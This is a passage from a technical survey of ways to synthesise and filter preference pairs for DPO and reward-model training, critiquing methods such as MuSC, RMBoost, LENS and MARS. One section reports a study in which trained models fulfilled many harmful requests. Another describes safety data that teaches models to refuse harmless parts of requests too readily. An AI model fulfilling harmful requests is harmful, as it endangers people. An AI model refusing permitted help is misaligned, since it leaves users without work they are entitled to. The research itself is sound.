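| None | 33.6 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary DPO, step 60 | 36.2 | 88.5 | 86.9 | 76.1 | 66.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 34.4 | 87.4 | 87.2 | 75.8 | 66.1 |
| With shuffled prompts | 33.2 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 77.4 | 68.3 |
| With mechanical reversal | 32.6 | 88.6 | 86.9 | 77.9 | 69.3 |
| BPS | 35.5 | 90.3 | 87.9 | 79.2 | 70.5 |

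Ordinary DPO improved the first turn of a conversation but made later turns worse. By the third turn, it scored below the untrained model in all eight languages tested. BPS scored higher than the untrained model in every turn, and its lead over ordinary DPO grew from 0.7 points in the first turn to 4.3 in the third.

Mechanical reversal gave about 70% of that third-turn advantage. Shuffled prompts gave half of it, although they had nothing to do with the responses, so part of the benefit must come from having any reversed labels at all, presumably because they stop DPO from lowering the probability of the failed responses so far. On IFBench, however, both substitutes scored below the untrained model, so the match between prompt and response matters there.

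The comparison also depends on the checkpoint, since ordinary DPO scored higher on IFBench at step 60 than BPS did at step 100. The comparison at step 100 also slightly favours BPS, because its dataset is larger and the model has therefore seen each pair about 1.9 times, compared with 2.2 for ordinary DPO. But stopping early would not have prevented the fall in later turns, which was already present at step 60.

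The IFEval advantage is probably smaller than the three points in the table. Over three seeds, BPS averaged 88.8 and ordinary DPO 87.8.

### Longer answers

Ordinary DPO also made the model's answers much longer. On IFBench, their average length rose from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, compared with 2,565 for BPS. The researchers suggest that longer answers may be a way to cover more instructions.

Another explanation is that many answers failed to stop where they should have. The evaluation cut off responses at 8,192 tokens. About two thirds of the answers would have had to reach this limit to produce an average of 5,920 tokens, if the rest had kept their old average length. The model can't have copied such lengths from its training data, because training limited the prompt and response together to 1,536 tokens. Such long answers fit the idea that DPO moved probability away from both responses in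 each pair and towards text unlike either of them.

Other abilities followed a similar pattern. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the untrained model scored 48.9, ordinary DPO 45.4 and BPS 48.5. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the scores were 86.7, 84.3 and 87.0. These results suggest that BPS preserves general ability, but they are only indirect evidence about semantic quality, because neither people nor a judge model compared ordinary open-ended answers in any of these tests.

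### The share of reversed pairs

The researchers also varied the number of reversed pairs for each ordinary pair:

| Reversed pairs per ordinary pair | IFBench | Multi-IF, all turns | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.4 | 76.4 | 45.4 |
| 0.10 | 35.3 | 78.6 | 46.5 |
| 0.195 | 35.5 | 79.2 | 48.5 |
| 0.30 | 32.8 | 78.4 | 47.3 |

Most of the gain in instruction-following came with the first 0.10, about 144 reversed pairs. A developer with a small budget could stop there, although the programming score kept rising up to 0.195.

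The drop at 0.30 is harder to interpret. With 1,443 ordinary pairs, this ratio requires 433 reversed pairs, but only 282 had passed validation. The run must have repeated some reversed pairs, added others from elsewhere or left out ordinary ones, and any of these could have affected the scores. The ratio of 0.195 comes from keeping every reversed pair that passed, not from tuning. Treating it as a rule for other methods would be unwise, because their reversed labels may be less reliable.

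### Do people agree with the reversed labels?

A reversed label is only useful if a user who wrote the new prompt would agree with it. To check this, three annotators judged each of 200 held-out cases, half with prompts from Gemini and half with prompts from Kimi. They saw the new prompt and the two responses in random order, without the label. The table shows majority votes:

| | Gemini | Kimi |
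|---|---|---|
| Prefer the originally rejected response | 100% | 98% |
| The response satisfies the new prompt | 100% | 87% |
| The prompt reads like a natural request | 99% | 83% |
| The prompt gives away the response | 0% | 1% |
| Pass on all four counts | 99% | 67% |

This is the strongest evidence for BPS. People almost always preferred the response labelled as better, whereas a program that reverses labels based on length can label the worse answer as better. The result also answers the objection that the teacher only agreed with itself, at least about which response is better.

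However, the last row shows how much data quality depends on the teacher. A third of the cases Kimi had validated still failed on at least one count. The training data came only from Gemini, which wrote the hints, selected the failures, wrote the new prompts and checked the finished pairs, so a weakness in Gemini could affect every step. A weaker teacher would probably produce more prompts that the "winning" response doesn't fully satisfy.

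Having a second model check the work is a cheap improvement. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applied the same idea to software agents. For each failed run, it wrote a new goal that the run did achieve. Two different models had to accept the new goal, and a filter removed runs with serious errors. Together, these measures cut the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. The second judge added $1.20 to the cost of processing 3,000 runs. Agents trained on data checked by two different judges also scored about half a point higher than agents trained on data checked twice by the same judge.

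The main BPS results all come from one 4-billion-parameter student model. In smaller checks on two other Qwen models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, BPS scored 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than ordinary DPO on IFBench. The two-prompt result has not been confirmed on a larger model or on one from another family.

Reinforcement learning may work better for developers who mainly want a model to follow instructions more closely. *Replay Failures as Successes* used the same 4-billion-parameter student and raised its IFBench score from 29.9 to 40.5 by training on about 16,000 prompts and rewarding each response that met all its instructions. BPS raised the share of prompts that the student followed completely only from 31.0% to 32.3% under strict marking. But BPS needs no sampling during training, and one run took about 12 minutes on eight GPUs, not counting the teacher's work.

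## Generating prompts and responses with a language model

Bidirectional Preference Synthesis has a teacher write new prompts for existing responses. A language model can also write the responses, so a developer isn't limited to those in an existing dataset. If the houseplant pair has no short answer that mentions drainage, a model can write one. The instructions can concern tone or audience, which no program can check, and they usually sound more like what a person would ask.

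The labels become less certain, though. In LIFT, a program counts the words to determine which response meets the limit. When a developer asks a model for a deliberately worse response, that response is labelled as worse because of the request, but it may not actually be worse. Model-written text also has patterns typical of the model that produced it, such as a frequent opening phrase or a certain length. If one model writes the chosen responses and another writes the rejected ones, the model in training can learn these patterns instead of differences in quality.

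### Leaving out part of the instructions

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MuSC*, obtain a worse response by giving the model an incomplete prompt. The model in training writes everything, so the method needs no teacher:

1. The model splits a complex prompt into separate requirements. Prompts with fewer than three or more than ten are left out.
2. A program drops 30% of the requirements at random, but never the first, which usually states the task.
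3. The model writes one prompt from the full list and another from the shortened list.
4. It answers both. The answer to the full prompt becomes the chosen response, and the answer to the shortened prompt becomes the rejected one. Training pairs both answers with the full prompt.

One of their examples is a prompt for a four-line poem about the night, with five words in each line and no reference to the moon or stars. The shortened prompt omits the number of lines and the ban on mentioning the moon or stars. The rejected poem has three lines and mentions stars. The chosen poem has four lines, but its first word is "Moonlight", so it also breaks the ban. The chosen poem is still the better of the two, but training on this pair rewards mentioning moonlight as well as writing four lines.

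Such flaws are probably common, because MuSC doesn't check whether the chosen response complies. On CFBench, a benchmark of prompts with several requirements, Llama-3-8B-Instruct met 64% of the requirements before training and met all of them in 24% of prompts. Suppose it meets a stated requirement 64% of the time and an unstated one 30% of the time by chance, and that the two responses are independent. For a single dropped requirement, the chosen response would then comply and the rejected one fail in 45% of pairs. In 11% the reverse would happen, and in 44% both would comply or both would fail. The 30% is only a guess, but a pair can be mislabeled even when the procedure is followed correctly.

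MuSC also changes the DPO loss so that some tokens count more than others. Let H_full be the model's entropy at a given token (its uncertainty about what comes next) after the full prompt, and H_short its entropy after the shortened prompt. The weights are

chosen response: min(2, H_full / H_short)

rejected response: min(2, H_short / H_full)

If the full prompt halves the entropy from 2 to 1, a token at that point gets a weight of 2 in the rejected response and 0.5 in the chosen one. The higher weight in the rejected response makes sense when the full prompt has made the model confident of a different word. But entropy doesn't depend on which word follows, so if the model is confident of the word that the rejected response uses, the loss puts extra weight against a word that fits the full prompt.

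The weights nevertheless helped. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on 2,000 existing prompts or on prompts that the model wrote itself. CFBench is the share of prompts with every requirement met, and AlpacaEval 2 is the length-controlled score:

| Training | CFBench, existing prompts | AlpacaEval 2, existing prompts | CFBench, own prompts | AlpacaEval 2, own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
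| None | 24% | 21.1 | 24% | 21.1 |
| MuSC pairs, equal weights | 30% | 21.0 | 28% | 21.5 |
| MuSC pairs, MuSC weights | 30% | 23.7 | 32% | 23.9 |

With equal weights, the pairs improved compliance and left general answer quality about where it was. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, went from 59.2 to 61.0 with existing prompts but fell to 56.7 with the model's own. The MuSC weights raised it to about 62 in both cases. Small differences on CFBench deserve little trust, because the paper gives both 30% and 34% for what seems to be the same model. (The AlpacaEval 2 score and the average answer length match exactly.)

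How the developer damages the prompt strongly affects the results. Huang and colleagues also tried replacing requirements with their opposites before generating the rejected response. For the Llama model, this lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.1 to 18.9, while dropping requirements raised it to 23.4. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both changes raised the score, but dropping requirements worked better. Dropping too many requirements also hurt general answers. Huang and colleagues suspect that opposites produce responses too far from the original. Reverse Preference Optimization, which also uses opposites, avoids this problem by keeping the responses and changing only the prompt.

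Having a small model correct itself worked much worse. In one comparison, the model answered a prompt and then wrote a correction, which was used as the better response in training. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.1 to 8.0 with prompts the model wrote itself and to 6.2 with existing prompts. Unlike the student in Bidirectional Preference Synthesis, this model had no hints from a teacher. Sun and colleagues also compared MuSC with their own method, and the section on testing reward models gives the scores.

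### Choosing the label before writing the response

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets the preference label before the second response is written, because a model judge that compares two finished responses has to weigh accuracy, completeness and style at once and often mislabels the pair. A language model first answers the prompt. The developer then asks it for a second response that is better or worse than the first, and lists aspects on which the two may differ. For questions about a set of Wikipedia passages, the aspects are relevance and coherence, factual accuracy, and completeness. The model picks a few of them and rewrites the answer accordingly.

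In the houseplant example, the first response might be the 180-word answer. If the model is then asked for a less complete and less accurate one, it could leave out drainage and recommend watering every day. The pair doesn't need a judge to label it, because the second response was meant to be worse. As an optional last step, a model judge compares the two responses, and the developer discards the pair if the judge disagrees with the planned label. This check removed about a quarter of the pairs.

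Shen and colleagues defend the method with a formula for how far synthetic training data depart from human-labelled data. For each example, they divide its probability in the synthetic data by its probability in the human data, so a ratio of 1 means no distortion. Suppose people prefer the first of two responses 95% of the time, and a model judge reverses the correct label 10% of the time. The judge then labels the second response the winner with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, which is 2.8 times the human rate of 0.05. The ratio for the label "first response wins" is about 0.9. Training therefore gives far too much weight to wrong labels.

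For RMBoost, the ratio is

Pr(l) · Pr(y₂ | x, y₁, l, I) / (Pr*(l | x, y₁, y₂) · Pr(y₂ | x))

where l is the planned label, I is the instruction to write a better or worse response, and Pr* is the probability that people would choose that label. The two terms with y₂ in front of the bar measure how much the instruction changes what the model writes. Shen and colleagues drop the other two terms, arguing that each pair can appear in both orders, which makes the two labels equally common.

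That argument works for Pr(l), the overall frequency of each label, but not for Pr*(l | x, y₁, y₂), which concerns one particular pair. Swapping the order of the houseplant answers doesn't make people indifferent between them. If the model fails to make the second response worse, people will rarely agree with the planned label, and the ratio becomes large for the same reason as with a bad judge. So the formula shows the advantage of RMBoost only if the model usually follows the instruction. The discarded quarter suggests that it often doesn't, though some of those disagreements must be the judge's mistakes.

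In the experiments, the synthetic pairs worked as a supplement and were a poor substitute for the original data. The table shows how often a small reward model, Gemini-Nano-2, agreed with the labels of held-out pairs:

| Test set | Original pairs only | RMBoost pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA Feedback | 67.6% | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 93.0% | 79.3% | 94.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 80.5% | 73.4% | 82.8% |

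These tests have no added checkable instructions, so they measure something close to semantic quality (for UltraFeedback, agreement with GPT-4's ratings). The mixed data improved results on them slightly. The ratio of synthetic to original pairs matters, though. In a trial with seven synthetic pairs for every original one, adding the synthetic data could lower accuracy.

The list of aspects seems to be the useful part. When Shen and colleagues replaced it with a plain request for a good or bad response, the accuracy of another small model on QA Feedback fell from 68.0% to 63.7%. RLCD, an older method that asks separately for a good and a bad response, came within 0.4 to 1.6 points of RMBoost for Gemini-Nano-2 when the synthetic data was mixed with original pairs. A variant of RMBoost that uses an existing good answer as the chosen response is worth trying because the model only has to write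 a worse one. It did better than standard RMBoost on two of the three datasets.

In both RMBoost and RLCD, the better response tends to be longer, so a reward model trained on the data can learn to prefer longer responses.

### Rewriting a response to change only its length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to remove this habit with counterfactual rewriting, which changes one property of a response while holding the others fixed. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variant:

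- Some variants keep the content and change the length. The model shortens a response by cutting filler and repetition, or lengthens it by adding them.
- Other variants keep the length and change the content, for example by removing details or replacing facts with false ones.

This produced about 945,000 new pairs. A small classifier checked whether the content had stayed the same or changed as intended, and removed very few pairs.

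GPT-4o-mini shortens the 180-word houseplant answer (A) to 120 words, the length of the other answer (B), while keeping the advice about drainage. If a reference reward model prefers A to B but prefers B to the shortened version (A′), Kim and colleagues conclude that A won because of its length. They count a pair as biased when more than half of its comparisons reverse like this. They then train on B as the winner over A′, and on A as the winner over a degraded version of A with the same length.

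The label for B and A′ is the method's weak point. A′ has the same content as A, and it explains drainage while B doesn't, so a careful reader would probably prefer A′. The method marks B as better because replacing A with A′ reversed the reference model's ranking, but that reversal may itself reflect the bias. A model that favors long text will give A′ a lower score than A, and Kim and colleagues then turn that mistake into a training label. They had also removed the original human preferences before this step, so no human label could correct the reference model's ranking.

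They call that model OpenLLaMA-3B and elsewhere list it separately from the version trained as a reward model. If they used the plain language model, its scores would mean very little. Its preference reversed often enough that 47% of the pairs counted as biased, about what one might expect from arbitrary scores.

The results are odd too. In the table, the shorter-winner test contains only pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter response. The last two columns describe a language model trained with each reward model, judged against Llama-2-7B-chat:

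| Reward model | RewardBench | Shorter-winner test | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48.6% | 24.9% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| The same, after counterfactual training | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.2% | 1,118 |
| ODIN, an older method against length bias | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |

Random guessing would score 50% on both of the first two tests. Counterfactual training removed the reward model's strong preference for long answers, but there is no sign here that the model learned to recognise good content. Its accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The average doesn't show this drop because accuracy rose on safety and reasoning questions.

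Still, the trained language model's length-corrected win rate nearly doubled. Shorter answers alone can't explain this, because ODIN's answers were even shorter and did worse. The uncorrected win rate rose much less, from 28.5% to 32.6%, so much of the improvement comes from the correction for length. Varying one property at a time is a sound idea, and Cai and colleagues used similar rewrites in their tests. But a developer who does this should keep the human label with the content, so that A′ beats B whenever people preferred A to B.

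### Harm from mixing writers

The clearest evidence that the choice of which model writes the responses can do damage comes from safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 10,000 prompts, but built the response pairs in different ways. In some datasets, the model being trained wrote both responses, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In others, GPT-4o or a larger open model wrote the chosen response, and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. In a third group, a pool of six or eleven models wrote the responses, and a reward model again picked the chosen and rejected ones.

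The results hardly support the abstract's claim that data from several models improve performance on general tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning was between 0.56 and 0.58 with every method, and the original dataset already gave 0.58. The differences were just as small for the other five models. The tests are also mostly multiple-choice, so they are a poor measure of the quality of longer answers.

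Safety was a different matter. After training on prompts about safety, each model answered 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether it had fully complied. These are averages over the six models:

| Source of the pairs | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Own responses, ranked by a reward model | 14% |
| Responses from eleven models, ranked by a reward model | 22% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% |
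| Responses from six models, ranked by a reward model | 28% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% |
| A larger open model's response over the model's own | 55% |
| The dataset's human-chosen response over the model's own | 57% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to surface cues. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected responses nearly perfectly. When the model wrote both the chosen and rejected responses itself, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped. They conclude that the model had learned to recognise GPT-4o's style but had learned little about safety.

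The DPO loss makes this plausible. If style alone produces a margin of 6, the gradient's magnitude is only about 0.002, so training almost stops before the model learns from differences in content.

But the comparison mixes two changes, because in the three worst methods the developer also assumed that the outside response was safer, without checking. If both responses refuse a harmful request, or both comply, a model can learn only style from the pair. The methods that use a reward model give a fairer comparison. Among them, adding other models' responses raised the rate from 14% to 22% or 28%. The increase appeared in all six models, so mixing writers probably does some harm by itself, but much less than the results of the three worst methods suggest.

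The researchers also did not find out which cue was responsible. They took the pairs with human-chosen responses and removed differences in length, formatting and relevance, one at a time. The rate for the model they tested went from 51% to 49%, 60% and 53%, respectively. With only 100 requests, a difference of a few points isn't meaningful. An easily separated dataset isn't always bad, since good and bad answers should differ. Across all their datasets, safety was best at moderate separability, where the classifier had some success but made many mistakes.

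For augmentation, it is better to have the same model write both responses where possible, as MuSC and Bidirectional Preference Synthesis do. RMBoost also uses one model for both, but instructing a model to write badly can leave its own traces in the response. A developer can test for these traces by training a small classifier on the responses without their prompts. If the classifier picks the preferred response almost every time, the pairs probably contain a shortcut.

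### Several requests in one prompt

A model can also write prompts that combine different goals. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, apply this to the conflict between helpfulness and safety. If all the safety prompts in the training data contain only a harmful request, a short refusal is always an acceptable answer, and a model trained on them may learn to refuse too readily. When the team sampled 16 responses to such prompts, more than 30% of the safe responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 made little difference.

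One method has a language model merge a safety prompt with an ordinary request, so that a good answer has to help with one part and stay safe on the other. The model being trained answers several versions of the merged prompt. The chosen response is the most helpful of the safe ones, and the rejected response is the least helpful of the unsafe ones. The method keeps the version with the largest gap in helpfulness between the chosen and rejected responses.

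The winner is both safer and more helpful, so this label doesn't trade one criterion against another, as a reversed label in M-LIFT does. A model can therefore learn it without lowering the value of good answers. But the model isn't trained on hard choices, such as whether to prefer a very helpful answer that is slightly unsafe.

Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs together with ordinary helpfulness data gave a safety rate of 96.5% and a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. Ordinary DPO on the unmerged prompts gave 56.2% and 71.1%. A method that also selects its pairs carefully but keeps the original prompts reached 94.0% and 70.1%. So careful selection accounts for nearly all of the gain in safety, while the merged prompts seem to account for the gain in helpfulness. The tests contain separate helpful and harmful requests, so they don't measure how well the model handles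 requests that combine the two.

### Contrasts over several turns

Most preference pairs differ only in the last response of a conversation. A mistake in an early turn can matter more, for example if the user says the plant is a cactus and the model forgets this two questions later. *MUSIC* (December 2025) addresses this by generating, without human labels, pairs of whole conversations that differ over several turns. It adds these pairs to an existing preference dataset and uses the result to train a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. On multi-turn conversations, the reward model's judgments matched those of strong model judges more often than the baselines' did, and it kept its accuracy on ordinary single-turn tests.

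One label now has to cover a whole conversation. If the worse conversation goes wrong in its second turn and then recovers, the label still counts against the good turns that follow. Reward models can handle this because they give the whole conversation one score. DPO has a further problem because the user may reply differently once the two conversations diverge, in which case the later responses no longer answer the same prompt. The β log Z(x) terms for those turns then generally don't cancel, as in the prompt comparisons described earlier.

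This kind of data could be useful for developers who add instructions to prompts. Ordinary DPO on single-turn pairs made later turns worse in the experiments with Bidirectional Preference Synthesis. A reward model that is given only final turns might not detect such a decline.

### Generating embeddings instead of text

All of these methods pay for a language model to write text, and the reward model then turns that text into numbers. *LENS* (September 2025) generates the numbers directly. It works with embeddings, the vectors in which a language model represents a prompt and response, and a reward model's last layer needs only such a vector to compute a score:

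1. A language model computes the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in existing pairs.
2. A variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs them from it, learns to reproduce these embeddings.
3. The method adds a little random noise to the codes of both responses and decodes them into two new embeddings. The new pair keeps the old label.
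4. The reward model trains on the original and the new pairs.

The researchers prove that the new pairs approximately preserve the original order. A simplified version of the argument assumes that moving an embedding by a distance d changes its true reward by at most K · d, and that the noise and the imperfect reconstruction together move each embedding by at most ε. Each reward then changes by at most Kε, so the margin between the two changes by at most 2Kε, and the order stays the same if the original margin was larger than that. With K = 2 and ε = 0.1, the margin changes by at most 0.4, so a pair with a margin of 1 keeps at least 0.6, but a pair with a margin of 0.3 could reverse.

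The guarantee therefore depends on a faithful autoencoder, small noise and a reward that changes smoothly. It also assumes the original labels are correct, and a wrong label produces more wrong labels. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for semantic quality, because two similar explanations of repotting are usually about equally good. It is a poor assumption for checkable instructions, such as a hard limit of 150 words, because adding one word to a 150-word answer hardly changes its embedding but breaks the limit. LENS is better suited to extending ordinary preference data than to teaching a model about limits.

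On standard reward-model benchmarks, LENS did better than methods that generate text. It also produced pairs 18 times faster, with a generator about 16,000 times smaller. A developer who already has embeddings could add many pairs with very little computation.

The pairs are useful only for reward models, because DPO needs the probability of each word in a response and these responses are embeddings, which contain no words. Nobody can check them by reading, either. A reader can spot the moonlight in MuSC's chosen poem, and can see that the label is wrong by comparing A′ with B. With an embedding, a developer can only look up the nearest real response and hope that the two mean the same thing.

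## Filtering synthetic pairs before training

A developer can check synthetic text pairs before any model trains on them, starting with the check that takes the least effort. First, a program can test whether the responses follow or break the instructions as the label implies. The next check is whether the chosen response is good in itself. The third is whether the gap between the responses is suitable, since it should be large enough that the label isn't close to random but not so large that the pair is trivial. The check that takes the most effort is whether the responses differ in the respect that the developer wants to teach.

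### Instructions and answer quality

The program's test should match how the developer built the pair. In an M-LIFT pair, only the winner should comply with the length limit, but in a LIFT pair with a loose limit, both responses should. The developer should rerun the program after any step that changes the text, because a paraphrase can push a 148-word answer over a 150-word limit.

This check isn't enough by itself. Removing the pairs that failed the check raised Tulu 3's IFEval score by only about one point. A program also can't assess the quality of the preferred answer, which seems to matter more for DPO than anything else about the pair.

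Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, took five responses to each prompt, ranked them from best to worst with a large reward model, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs of them. These are the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. Before DPO, it scored 12.7.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
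|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Using a better rejected response lowered the score by at most 2.9 points, while using a worse chosen response lowered it by up to 10.7. A worse chosen response also narrows the reward gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues tested the effects of chosen-response quality and gap size separately. Widening the average gap from 1.34 to 4.51 reward points with the same chosen responses raised the score only from 28.4 to 29.2. Using better chosen responses while keeping the gap at about 3.5 raised it from 24.3 to 33.0.

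They also derive a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities of y among the chosen and the rejected responses. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_l cancels π_ref, and the trained model reproduces the chosen responses, so it can't be better than they are. But with β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its probability multiplied by about 1,000, before normalisation. The chosen responses therefore set a strict limit on quality only in a special case, and the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

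These results suggest a risk in reversing labels, because a reversed pair uses the response that annotators ranked lower as the chosen one. This lowers the average quality of the chosen responses, even if the reversed label is right for its prompt. Poor chosen responses can also harm instruction following. With prompts from a version of OpenAssistant, the IFEval score fell from 74.3 before DPO to 72.3 with the best responses as chosen and to 66.5 with low-quality ones. However, every chosen response in the low-quality run was poor, whereas M-LIFT reverses only a third of its labels.

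A developer can set a minimum quality for the chosen response. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (CAPS) requires a score of at least 6 out of 10 from a model judge. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a minimum that changes during training. It uses a reward model to compare the dataset's responses with responses from the model being trained, and discards the dataset responses that are worse.

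### How far apart the responses should be

The developer also has to pick the rejected response, usually by sampling several responses, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that this method stops helping, and can even hurt, as the number of samples grows.

They sampled 200 responses per prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each prompt they picked seven responses: the ones with the lowest and highest scores, the one closest to the mean μ, and those closest to one and two standard deviations σ on either side of it. They then trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results came from a chosen response at μ + 2σ or the maximum and a rejected response at μ − 2σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a length-controlled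 win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than the usual practice. Results were much worse when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one, with a win rate of 34.6% for μ + 2σ and μ + σ.

Pairing the highest-scoring of 200 responses with the lowest-scoring produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which led Xiao and colleagues to suspect overfitting. The lowest-scoring response may be off-topic or garbled, and a model learns little from rejecting it.

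For developers who can't generate 200 samples, they suggest using the worst of five random responses instead of one at μ − 2σ. If the scores are normally distributed, though, the worst of five averages only 1.16σ below the mean. The shortcut still worked, so the exact position probably matters less than choosing a response that is clearly worse but not the worst available.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filter existing human-labelled pairs by the same kind of gap. They train a reward model on the whole dataset, use it to compute |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)| for every pair, then train a new one on only the pairs with the largest differences.

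Their reason is that a single label overstates how sure people are. If 55% of annotators would prefer the first response, the label still records it simply as the better one. To test whether small differences identify pairs that divide annotators this closely, the researchers had GPT-4 judge each of 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times. GPT-4 agreed with the human label less than half the time in the 20% of pairs with the smallest differences, and 83% of the time in the 20% with the largest.

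The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen response:

| Model and method | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

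Lin and colleagues report results at the best share of pairs for each model, which makes the method look slightly better, but filtering beat random selection at nearly every share they tried. Training on the pairs with the smallest differences produced reward models that were right less than half the time.

After filtering, the reward models ranked about as many test pairs correctly as before, but their "calibrated accuracy", the average of σ(margin), rose. This average measures how confident a model is and can rise without any new correct rankings. The better win rates may therefore come from clearer rewards during RLHF.

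Because the formula uses the absolute value of the score difference, it keeps pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one. Many such pairs in ordinary data are probably mislabelled, but those in augmented data include correctly reversed pairs whose instructions the reward model hasn't learned to account for. A program can tell the correctly reversed pairs from the mislabelled ones by checking the answers against the instruction.

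### Discarding hard pairs or multiplying them

Others put their effort into exactly the pairs that Lin and colleagues throw away. Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, have a small language model paraphrase the chosen and rejected responses, and give most of the paraphrases to pairs with margins near zero. Before each round of training, pair i gets this share of the budget:

q_i = exp(−τ|m_i|) / Σ_j exp(−τ|m_j|)

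where m_i is the pair's current margin and τ controls how strongly the method favours small margins. Suppose a tiny dataset has three pairs with margins of 0.1, 1 and 3, τ is 1, and the budget is 50 paraphrases. The pairs get 34, 14 and 2. If half of each number go to the chosen response and half to the rejected one, and every version of one can meet every version of the other, this makes 18 × 18 = 324 pairs from the hardest original, 64 from the middle one and 4 from the easiest.

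The justification for adding low-margin pairs is based on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes with the margin. At margin m, the curvature is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), or 0.25 at m = 0, 0.20 at m = 1 and 0.05 at m = 3. Where the loss curves more, the data determine the model's parameters more precisely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for a reward model that is linear in fixed features, adding low-margin pairs raises the average curvature in every direction. The proof requires the new pairs to vary enough in their features. It also assumes that every original pair has a larger margin than every augmented one, which they acknowledge is a simplification. This can't be literally true, because MARS makes the augmented pairs from originals with low margins.

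The experiments give MARS modest support. Reward models trained with MARS were more accurate than those trained with evenly distributed paraphrases on all three datasets. The team then used these reward models to train two language models of about 1 billion parameters. But the language models trained with MARS reward models won only 51% to 58% of comparisons against those trained with the even-distribution reward models, and four of the six results were 51% or 52%. A 3-billion-parameter model judged the comparisons.

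The two approaches conflict because a low margin can have two causes. The responses may be about equally good, in which case the label is unreliable and copying it spreads the noise. Or one may be clearly better in a way the model hasn't learned to recognise, in which case more examples should help. The curvature argument applies equally to both cases, because σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is the same whichever response is preferred. In the example, a wrong label on the hardest pair would become 324 wrong labels.

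The timing of the measurement explains part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues compute margins after training on the full dataset, so a small margin suggests that the pair contained nothing for the model to learn. MARS starts with an off-the-shelf model that ranks pairs with close to chance accuracy, so many of its early low margins only show that training hasn't happened yet.

*Less is More* (2025) found that the size of a pair's margin on UltraFeedback often differs between an external reward model and the reward implied by a DPO model. Its method gives a pair low priority if the margin from any one source is small. *APLOT* (2025) changes the loss instead of the data, so that reward model training focuses on pairs with similar responses.

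A developer can reconcile the two by confirming the label before looking at the margin. Suppose a reward model gives almost the same score to the two houseplant answers under a 150-word limit. A program counts 120 words in one and 180 in the other, so if the limit is strict, the label is right and the model needs more pairs like it. If the label records only one person's preference between two similar answers, the developer should collect more votes or drop the pair. Neither team tested this combination. The revised version of *MARS* (2026) comes closer to it by also using semantic distance to increase the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, which makes them easier to tell apart but doesn't confirm which is better.

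### Checking what the difference is about

A pair can pass all these checks and still train a model toward the wrong behavior. For example, a developer may want answers that cite primary sources, and the chosen response may cite them but also be clearer and twice as long as the rejected one. The label doesn't specify which of these differences matters, so DPO can reinforce any of them.

CAPS addresses this by starting from a written standard, called a criterion:

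1. A language model writes ten realistic requests for which the criterion might matter, without quoting it.
2. Models of different sizes write 20 responses to each request.
3. Two judges score every response from 1 to 10. One sees the criterion and scores how well the response meets it. The other doesn't see it and scores overall quality.
4. A test on all the responses to a request decides whether the criterion matters there.
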